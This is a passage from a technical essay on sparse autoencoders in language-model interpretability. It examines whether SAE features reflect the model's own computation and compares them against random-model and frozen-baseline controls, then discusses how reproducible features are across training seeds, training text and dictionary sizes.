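The fourth example concerns directions that exist only because a network needed several neurons to compute one thing. Suppose that a feed-forward block with ten neurons approximates the square of a number:

$$x^2 \approx \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_j x + b_j)$$

The ten neuron values form a ten-dimensional activation, but the output depends only on their weighted sum, which is the position along the direction $\mathbf{w}$. Movement in the nine directions perpendicular to $\mathbf{w}$ has no effect on the output. The activation still varies along them as $x$ changes, so an SAE has to reconstruct that variation too, and its features are unlikely to line up with $\mathbf{w}$.

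Here a researcher could find $\mathbf{w}$ by looking at the output weights. That gets much harder if a block with 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 such functions, each using ten neurons that it shares with other functions. An SAE could then learn many directions that no later part of the model uses, but that activate on the right subject matter because they belong to the right calculation. These directions would look interpretable in top-activating excerpts, and a researcher would notice the problem only when trying to work out how they affect the next layer.

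This concern applies most directly to SAEs trained on the neurons inside a feed-forward block. In the small example, only the approximation of $x^2$ reaches the residual stream, so a residual-stream SAE, like those Ronge and colleagues used, would never receive the nine unused directions. Defenders of SAEs also point out that the extra features would at least fire on inputs that require the model to compute $x^2$, so they are confusing but still related to the computation.

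### Is the world sparse, or the model?

Another critic uses an imaginary network that draws animals on request to make a broader argument. Its first thirty layers process the request and set fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw a shape from those variables. An SAE trained on the later layers would probably learn features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". But the drawing layers contain no giraffe variable. With suitable values for the fifty variables, the network would draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none.

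The critic's explanation is that the world is sparse, in that any one picture contains only a few of the many possible kinds of object. A list of kinds is therefore a sparse code for pictures. Useful variables tend to be dense, because a few of them can describe many things in combination. For example, a model might place objects on two scales, one for how tree-like they are and one for how large. An SAE could then learn a "bush" feature for small, moderately tree-like things and a "fir" feature for large, very tree-like things, even though the model uses only the two scales.

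The best reply is that a language model does many tasks. It may have fifty variables for drawing animals, but it also needs variables for Latin grammar, programming languages and political opinion, and most of these are irrelevant to any given text. The variables for each task are therefore sparse across text as a whole, even if they are all active together during that task. An SAE also has a limited number of features. With 32,768, it could have 1,000 specific features for each of 32 tasks, or 50 general ones for each of 655. This limit favours learning the general variables, although the sparsity penalty still favours features for specific combinations of them.

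We can't tell from the argument alone which pressure has the stronger effect in a real SAE. Training an SAE on a network with random weights gives some idea of how much the text contributes to the features, since such a network has learned no variables.

### Does the difference matter?

Some defenders of SAEs accept the distinction but doubt that it matters much. Suppose an SAE has features for "red square" and "red circle" when the model uses "red". Adding up the effects of both features on a later layer should give the effect of "red". They argue that the SAE therefore describes the same computation in human concepts, even if those concepts don't match the ones the model uses.

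The critics answer that the same defence works for raw neurons. The neurons represent an activation perfectly, and every feature of the model is some combination of them, but nobody considers that an explanation. If we have to reconstruct the real variables from later layers, the SAE leaves most of the mechanism unexplained. The critics seem right about mechanisms, but a person can learn something from the label "red square" that they can't learn from 4,096 unlabelled numbers, and that is already useful for some purposes.

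Preserving a pattern from a layer's input arguably also counts as computation, because it keeps the pattern available to every later layer. An SAE feature would then be evidence of what information the model has at that layer. This claim is reasonable but weak, since the tokens contain all the information in the text before the model computes anything.

Whether a feature is part of the model's computation may not matter to people who want to study text. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are most useful when researchers don't know in advance what concept they are looking for. When the concept is known, simpler methods often do better. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, in which classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly.

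Their main example of discovery is finding which concepts in news headlines predict engagement. Researchers train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, pick the features that predict engagement and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". Researchers can then test the hypothesis without the SAE by labeling headlines for the concept directly, so the result would not be affected if the feature missed half of the headlines about protests. This procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several other methods, and raters found them more helpful.

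Peng, Movva and colleagues extend the argument to discoveries about models. They say it's easy to check whether a supposed addition feature is active when a model adds, but this shows only that the feature fires. In their other example, a model had written a line of verse ending in "grab it", and researchers using a method similar to an SAE found an active feature for "rabbit", the word that would end the next line. The researchers took this as a sign that the model plans its rhymes and tested the idea by intervening on the model, which makes this example stronger than the first.

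### Firing with a concept and doing its job

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active on instances of the concept, and removing or changing it must remove or change the concept's role in the network's prediction. For example, part of a network represents addition if it's active whenever the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to do sums it could do before.

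Freiesleben argues that individual units in image classifiers often fail on both counts. In one well-known method, researchers matched a unit to a concept if the image region that activated the unit overlapped by at least 4% with the region people had labelled. Even the best examples overlapped by only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". When the researchers removed units, accuracy on the affected class fell by only about 8% on average, though the drop was 50% in one case.

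These results concern neurons, not SAE features, and redundancy could explain them. If 37 units carry information about airplanes, removing one may do little because the others still work. Freiesleben guesses that removing all 37 would also have only a minor effect. Still, the two conditions clearly apply to SAEs. The usual scores for descriptions test only the firing condition, and Hoang and Chatterjee (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that features with clear descriptions can have weak or unexpected effects on the output.

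A feature of the model in the critics' sense must affect the output, but meeting both conditions still wouldn't be enough to make something one. The combined "red square" feature meets both, even though the model computes with colour and shape separately. It is active on red squares, and removing it from $\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{s}$ leaves later layers with no information about either red or square.

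### Observations that would decide between them

Changing one part at a time could separate the two sets of features. Let $g$ be the activation of a neuron in the next feed-forward block, and compare the effect of a change in colour on squares and on circles:

$$\Delta = \left[g(\text{red square}) - g(\text{blue square})\right] - \left[g(\text{red circle}) - g(\text{blue circle})\right]$$

$\Delta$ is zero for a neuron that reads only colour or only shape. It is 1 for a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{x} - 1)$, and so fires only on red squares. If $\Delta$ were close to zero for nearly every neuron in the block, we should prefer separate features, while many large values would support combined ones. The test has to use neurons soon after the layer in question, because a model that reads colour and shape separately may still combine them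 later.

Researchers could also test new combinations, as in the unicorn case, by setting supposed variables to values that never occur together in the sample text and checking whether the output changes accordingly. If it does, the model is probably using the variables rather than a stored list of familiar cases. If a feature reflects only structure in the data, breaking that structure should not change what the model computes, just as moving a point off the curve did not change the sum of $x$ and $y$.

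Heimersheim proposes a test that uses almost no sample text. A person gets five real SAE features and five invented ones with similar properties, and has to identify the real ones using the model but no dataset beyond an individual prompt. The chance of sorting all ten correctly by guessing is 1 in 252. In small artificial networks, the weights visibly line up with the features, and theory predicts that a network suppresses noise along the directions it uses. If SAE features are features of the model, similar signs should distinguish them from the invented ones.

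Heimersheim's test checks only whether the model treats a direction as special, and researchers could still use text to name the direction afterwards. This addresses the objection that weights alone can't show what a feature means. Two classifiers could have identical weights and sort entirely different things, so anyone who wants to know whether a model is safe needs to know what its inputs are.

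The test's difficulty depends on the invented features. Random directions would probably be too easy to reject, and a combined feature such as "red square" might pass a comparison with them because later layers use both of its parts. To show whether an SAE divides the activations the way the model does, the test would have to include invented features that recombine real ones.

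## Do features look just as good when there is little or nothing learned to find?

In Heimersheim's proposal, a person has to tell real SAE features from invented ones. The proposal uses a null model, a comparison case in which researchers have removed or randomised the thing they hope to find. A placebo serves the same purpose in a drug trial. Many patients recover on a placebo, so recoveries are evidence for a drug only if they are more common among the patients who took the drug.

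Interpretability scores need the same kind of comparison. Let $S$ be a high score for a feature's description, and let $L$ be the claim that the feature reflects something learned. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(L \mid S)}{P(\text{not } L \mid S)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not } L)} \times \frac{P(S \mid L)}{P(S \mid \text{not } L)}$$

If high scores are as common when $L$ is false as when it is true, the last fraction is 1 and the score is no evidence for $L$. To estimate its denominator, researchers have to build cases in which $L$ is false.

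The language model and the SAE are both trained, so researchers can randomise either one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model and trained ordinary SAEs on it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE.

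### Language models with random weights

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, an open family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

- The ordinary trained model.
- A version with random numbers in place of every weight. The numbers have the same average and spread as the weights they replace.
- A version with the same kind of random weights, except that it keeps the trained vectors with which tokens enter the model and the trained matrix that turns the final vector into predictions.
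- The model as it stood before its first training step.
- A noise control, which has the trained weights but gives each token a new random starting vector every time it appears.

The researchers trained TopK SAEs with $K = 32$ and 64 features per residual stream dimension. They picked 100 features at random from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Explained variance was also more similar between the random and trained versions than between either and the noise control. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

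A hundred features per SAE is a small sample. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.15, the difference between two SAEs' average scores has a standard error of about 0.02. A small gap could therefore easily go unnoticed, though a large gap in the biggest model would have shown up.

The interpretability scores were also a poor guide to the SAE's quality. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers tried SAEs with only two features per dimension and $K = 4$. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse but had similar scores.

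In a transformer with random weights, a word such as "papers" still starts from the same vector each time and passes through the same layers. Attention to earlier tokens adds some variation, but the word's activations lie close together, so an SAE can learn a feature for them. The noise control removes this similarity between a word's activations.

Many features from the random models seem to follow single tokens. One feature from layer 12 of the untrained 6.9B model fires most strongly on "trainers" in passages about a tennis club, medical simulators and Asics shoes. Another, from layer 20 of the fully random version, fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The generated description of the "Stark" feature was "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". As with the "coff" feature in Llama, a string of letters was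 described as a concept.

Other descriptions, such as one that centres on the word "papers", were about right and deserve high scores. But a feature can fire predictably even without a trained model, so a high score doesn't show that the model has learned a concept.

The size of the SAEs may explain why the gap closes in larger models. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The SAEs for the 70M model have 32,768 features, too few for one per token, while those for the 6.9B model have 262,144. Heap and colleagues similarly guess that features become more specific as SAEs grow.

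### How many tokens does a feature respond to?

Heap and colleagues had expected random models to produce simpler features, so they also measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. Let $p_v$ be the share of a feature's total activation in its top-activating excerpts that falls on token $v$. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

It is 0 for a feature that fires only on "papers", and 3 bits for one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens.

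In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, so features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. In the random models, entropy was mostly lower and did not rise in this way. The interpretability scores had not shown this difference.

A feature can have high entropy without being abstract. The noise control had high entropy in every layer because its features fired on many tokens that had nothing in common. Entropy and interpretability scores are more informative together. In the random models, features that responded to more tokens tended to have worse descriptions, but some features in the trained model responded to many tokens and still had descriptions that predicted their firing well. Those features are the study's best candidates for something the model learned.

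The measure can also miss something the model has learned. A feature that fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers would have an entropy of 0, although it distinguishes two meanings of the word. Heap and colleagues accept that entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly and offer it as a proof of concept.

### Why can an SAE do well on a random network?

Heap and colleagues give two possible explanations. One is that the input already consists of sparse features in superposition, and random layers preserve them. Suppose that an input is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ holds the sparse feature activations, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

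$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The features now have different directions, but $\mathbf{z}$ is as sparse as before, so an SAE could find the same features in the output. This derivation leaves out the nonlinear steps in real layers.

The other explanation is that random networks make their input sparser. The researchers generated artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time, and passed it through a small random network. For comparison, they did the same with plain noise that had the same average and spread. SAEs could encode the network's input much more sparsely when it was the artificial data than when it was noise, for equally accurate reconstruction. The difference was small for the network's output. Word vectors also became easier to encode sparsely after passing through a random network.

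They leave open which explanation matters more for transformers. An increase in sparsity could help explain good reconstruction, but it can't by itself explain why the features can be described well. A sparse code for pure noise has no connection to the text, so no description based on the text could predict when its features fire. The interpretability scores probably depend on the regularity that the random layers preserve, especially the fact that each word starts from a fixed vector.

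### Comparisons that did find a difference

Heap and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that found clearer gaps between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, which fits the larger gap in the small Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues, in a 2024 study of board games, found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from chess games when the transformer was trained.

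Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess in that its meaningful parts are also rare. A word like "serendipitous" seldom appears, so a code that favours rare things will tend to capture it. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare.

A more important difference may be that Karvonen and colleagues compared features with facts about the board, such as whether a knight is on a particular square. The latest move usually doesn't reveal this, so a model has to combine the moves so far, and random layers are unlikely to do that correctly. The test of the Pythia features didn't require combining tokens in this way. If this explanation is right, comparing with random models works well when the tested property can't be read from the current token.

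In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter says that Karvonen, Samuel Marks and other researchers considered the Pythia results valid but partly a product of the scoring procedure. This account is second-hand but plausible, because random counterexamples make the test easy, as in the "stop" example, and a feature gets no extra credit for tracking a harder pattern.

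### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on data they had built from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. Researchers can't ensure such a match with a real language model.

They tested TopK and three other designs. BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens rather than for each token separately. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs are also trained to reconstruct the data from smaller, nested sets of their features, which encourages general features to form in the smallest set.

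When every true feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although each explained about 67% of the variance. For the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned feature, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

The researchers then made the features' frequencies uneven, as they are in language. The most common feature fired about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 316,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

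These percentages count a feature that almost never fires as heavily as one that fires constantly. The researchers spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so if an SAE recovers exactly the most common fraction $f$ of the features, those features account for about

$$1 - 10^{-4.3f}$$

of all firings. For $f = 0.08$ this is 55%, and for $f = 0.43$ it is 99%. The three weaker designs therefore missed more than 90% of the features but may have captured about half of the firings. That partly explains their good reconstruction. It doesn't help someone who browses the features one at a time, because most of the 3,200 features in these SAEs must have been mixtures, duplicates or unused. It also doesn't explain the results with equal frequencies, where no feature was more common than another.

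Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, report better recovery on artificial data that is more realistic in some ways. Their data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. These features overlap less than random directions like those of Korznikov and colleagues, with an average cosine similarity between nearest neighbours of about 0.15 rather than roughly 0.35. Some features also tend to occur together, and some can fire only when a more general one does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give their SAEs only 4,096 features because they assume that real SAEs also have fewer features than the language model does.

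Researchers treated each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature closest to it and computed an F1 score, which combines the share of the detector's firings that are correct with the share of the true feature's firings that it catches. The best SAE design reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels reached 0.97, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed.

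Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark data and found Matryoshka worst and TopK best. The two groups used different settings and measured recovery differently, so the ranking may depend on such choices.

Both groups found that reconstruction is a poor guide to recovery. The clearest case in *SynthSAEBench* is Matching Pursuit, a design that picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the highest explained variance but poor recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the true features overlap more, its explained variance rose and its recovery fell. It had apparently learned to use the overlaps to rebuild the activations without finding the features.

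### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. Most of their tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions are random and never change. Training can still adjust the encoder, and so when each feature fires.
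- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions are random and never change. Training can still adjust the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The study also used two tests that are common in work on SAEs, in addition to explained variance and interpretability scores. One is sparse probing, which starts from texts labelled for a concept, such as a person's profession or a programming language. Researchers find the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then train a simple classifier on that feature alone. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Other versions use several features.

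RAVEL tests whether researchers can use features to edit one fact and leave others alone. They replace some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", using a trained mask to choose which ones. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the edit makes the intended change and how often it preserves the other facts. An edit that does nothing gets 0 for the change and 1 for preservation, which averages to 0.5.

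These are the results for the BatchTopK design with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing (one feature) | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Guessing or doing nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

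The average interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. In their summary, the baselines score 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on RAVEL, while trained SAEs score 0.72 on both. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and each baseline falls well short of the trained SAEs on at least one measure.

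Their own tests also found that fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. They say the gap was not significant in roughly a quarter of the sparse probing and RAVEL comparisons, but the actual count is 19 of 60, or nearly a third. With only three training runs per SAE, a gap that isn't significant doesn't show that two SAEs are equally good.

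The RAVEL ties mean less than they seem to, because making no edit scores 0.5. At layer 12, the frozen-decoder SAE scores only 0.05 above that level, while the fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above it. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines come close there because none of the SAEs allow much editing. One frozen-decoder SAE for Llama had an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of 0.5, yet its RAVEL score was 0.485.

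### How random are the baselines?

All three baselines use activations from a trained language model, so even a random encoder direction can pick up information that Gemma learned. Sparse probing selects the most useful of 73,728 such directions for each concept. An accuracy of 0.64 with a frozen encoder is therefore not very surprising. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough set of features will contain some that correlate with a concept by chance.

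In the two decoder baselines, training also adjusts the encoder, which determines when features fire and how strongly. Sparse probing and interpretability scores depend only on this firing, so training can still improve both when the decoder is frozen. With a frozen encoder, most features score well below the fully trained average for interpretability, so a random firing rule does lower these scores.

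The near-tie in interpretability shows that a feature can have a good description even when its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction, stays close to a random starting point. A good description is therefore weak evidence about that direction.

Even the frozen decoder's directions in the table above are only partly random. The researchers drew them to match how Gemma's activations vary, so they favour directions in which the activations differ most. Compared with purely random directions, this raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57, or from 0.46 to 0.58 with the JumpReLU design.

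The soft-frozen decoder has much more freedom. A direction $\mathbf{d}$ that has moved as far as the rule allows from its start $\mathbf{d}_0$ is

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{d}_0 + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}_0$. Since $0.6^2 = 0.36$, training can choose 36% of the squared length. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, but this rule lets a feature reach about 0.6 with almost any direction.

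Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any soft-frozen feature can align exactly with a given true feature is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the baseline must succeed by combining nearly fixed random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments". But the rule lets each feature turn by up to 37 degrees, which isn't tiny, and partial alignment may be enough to score well.

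They also tested stricter limits. The next table puts those results beside the results for a frozen decoder with purely random directions:

| Lowest cosine similarity allowed | Squared length free to learn | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
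| No limit (fully trained) | 100% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Freeing 10% of the squared length closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance and 75% of the gap in RAVEL. The small learned part of each direction evidently accounts for much of the improvement, so "random" is a misleading label for these SAEs. But the table also supports the researchers' main complaint, because an SAE whose directions remain mostly random can equal a fully trained one on RAVEL. A good RAVEL score therefore doesn't show that an SAE's directions match the model's features.

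Sparse probing barely changes with the limit, and some of the variation may be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the standard tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For probing with one feature, he estimates that a difference between two single runs has to exceed about 0.035 to be reliable. For a newer version of the test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, the threshold is only 0.004.

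Chanin also checked sparse probing on artificial data, where he could directly measure how well an SAE had recovered the true features. For tasks that involved features the SAE had room to learn, the rank correlation between probing accuracy and recovery was between 0.48 and 0.87, so probing does carry information about recovery. It is less useful for good SAEs, because with 16 features per probe nearly all scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks, even though their recovery varied widely. He could not check interpretability scores or RAVEL this way, because artificial data has no text to describe and no language model to edit.

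### From average scores to particular features

The results from the random Pythia models and the artificial data show that neither a high interpretability score nor good reconstruction proves that an SAE has found learned features, since both can occur when the model has learned nothing or when the SAE has missed nearly all the true features. The frozen baselines give weaker evidence against relying on sparse probing and RAVEL. Trained SAEs often beat the baselines on these tests, but not by enough to show what the SAEs had learned. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the baselines alongside any new SAE and comparing their scores on each measure separately, which would be more informative than any score alone.

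These comparisons mostly use averages, so they don't settle whether a particular feature is learned. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more from trained transformers than from random ones. For a single feature, we can ask whether a random model could produce the same behaviour.

The Llama features that Ronge and colleagues tested differ in how easily a random transformer could produce them. Feature 29/30028 fires on both "coffee" and "coffin", and a random transformer could easily produce a feature for "coff". Feature 17/17320 fires on "Africa" after "coffee from". A random transformer is less likely to produce this feature, but it could, because random attention also mixes information from earlier words into the current one.

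Feature 18/9463 is more likely to reflect something the model learned, because it fires on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese. In a fully random model, the English and Japanese words for coffee would start from unrelated vectors, and the random layers would not be expected to bring them together. The translation test used only one passage, but it is better evidence of learning than a high average interpretability score. Training an SAE on a randomised copy of Llama and searching for any feature that fires on coffee terms in all three languages would test this reasoning.

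## Would another text sample, training run or dictionary size give the same features?

A trained language model has fixed weights, so it processes a given text the same way whichever SAE a researcher attaches to it. If two SAEs for the same layer have different features, at least part of the difference must come from their training. Researchers choose the training text, the number of features (the dictionary size) and L0, and a random seed determines the SAE's initial weights.

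Text about chemistry can make a model do things that text about football doesn't, so SAEs trained on the two could have some different features even if both track the model's computation. This can't explain differences between SAEs trained on the same model and text with different random seeds.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues raised this worry in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), before SAEs were used on language models. They studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, by running 624,712 sentences through it. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and novels. For each neuron they examined, they listed the ten sentences from a collection that activated it most.

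The text that most activates neuron 221 in the last layer follows a different pattern in each collection. The top Quora questions are about what particular songs mean. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets begin with dates, and those from novels describe people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who had used only one collection could have given the neuron a sensible name that didn't fit the others.

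Annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing which lists were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists from neurons, compared with 14% of the random lists. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four text collections. Random directions in BERT's activation space gave patterns about as often as neurons did, 82% of the time.

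Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, each collection covers only a narrow part of English, and a simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from using its vector. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to resemble each other, whatever the direction represents. Third, people see patterns that aren't there, and one annotator found patterns at nearly three times the rate of another.

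Still, BERT seems to have some directions that keep their meaning across texts. The researchers sorted each of the four text collections into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance would give 1.7% in one collection and almost none in all four.

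Sparse SAE features are somewhat less prone to this illusion than neurons. A neuron has ten top-activating examples in any collection of text, even one unrelated to its role, while a coffee feature should stay at zero in a collection that never mentions coffee. But a dense feature such as 15/3179 fires on nearly every token, so it would also have a top ten in any collection, and its label, "climate change", may describe only the collection that Neuronpedia used.

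### Training on different text

The BERT study changed the text used to interpret a fixed neuron, but an SAE's training text also affects which features it learns. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, but one used the Pile and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The table gives their explained variance, with L0 in brackets.

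| SAE trained on | Tested on conversations | Tested on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% (57) | 74.2% (71) |
| The Pile | 75.4% (75) | 80.8% (63) |

An SAE trained on the Pile and one trained on conversations each explained about six percentage points less variance on the other's text, while using more features. The gap was much larger for the refusal direction, which is the average difference between the model's activations at the end of harmful requests and at the end of harmless ones. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to reconstruct this direction better than the conversation SAE could with one.

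Kissane and colleagues then trained SAEs on the base model, which is Qwen before its chat training. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model for this task. They suggest that harmful requests are too rare in the Pile for an SAE to learn a feature for them.

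The study used only one small model and one SAE per combination of model and text, with no second seed. It compared the SAEs' reconstructions but didn't count how many features they had in common. Such a count would be hard to interpret without knowing how many features two SAEs share when they learn from the same text.

### Two runs on the same text

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether training runs that differ only in their random seed give the same features. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

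Features have no natural order, so the researchers first paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is not very strict, because at 0.7 one direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length.

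Two SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. Among nine such SAEs, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared 30%.

Letting each feature take its nearest neighbour gave practically the same percentage as one-to-one pairing, in which a feature can lose its best match to another feature. The similarities also fell into two groups, one high and one low, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact cutoff.

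The overlap varied with the training settings:

- SAEs with more features shared a smaller portion of them.
- Raising $K$ also reduced the overlap.
- Longer training increased it.
- On GPT-2, SAEs that used the standard penalty on activation agreed more than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity.

The SAEs in earlier studies of GPT-2 were smaller and used the standard penalty, which helps explain why those studies found more than 90% of features in both runs. Paulo and Belrose also report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Agreement between those SAEs is therefore weaker evidence that features are reproducible than it would be if their seeds differed.

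Features that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but some that appeared in only one run also had descriptions that scored well. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only about 0.10, and its description was about characters embedded in longer words. A researcher with only the second SAE might never have found the pattern in the citations.

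More training data makes SAE features more likely to match, but progress is slow. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on random subsets of activations with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on a small fraction of the data reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full versions. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the full version after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

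Interpretability scores did not reveal this, and they sometimes rose with less data. Choosing activations for variety instead of at random raised the scores in 79% of comparisons, although random selection gave better reconstruction. An SAE can therefore do well on the usual measures even if most of its features would have been different with more data.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under four assumptions, SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features as the data grow. Two of the assumptions are that training approaches the lowest possible loss and that all solutions with that loss contain the same features, but these are more or less the points in dispute. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between SAEs trained with different random seeds to the many solutions training can settle on, none of which is necessarily the best.

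### What happens in a larger dictionary?

Dictionary size changes an SAE's features in a more orderly way. One broad feature in a small SAE can become several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in an SAE with 1 million features, two in an SAE with 4 million and eleven in an SAE with 34 million.

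A larger dictionary can split a feature into more specific ones without contradicting the smaller dictionary, so splitting by itself is fairly harmless. The question is whether any dictionary size gives canonical features, which *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines as unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

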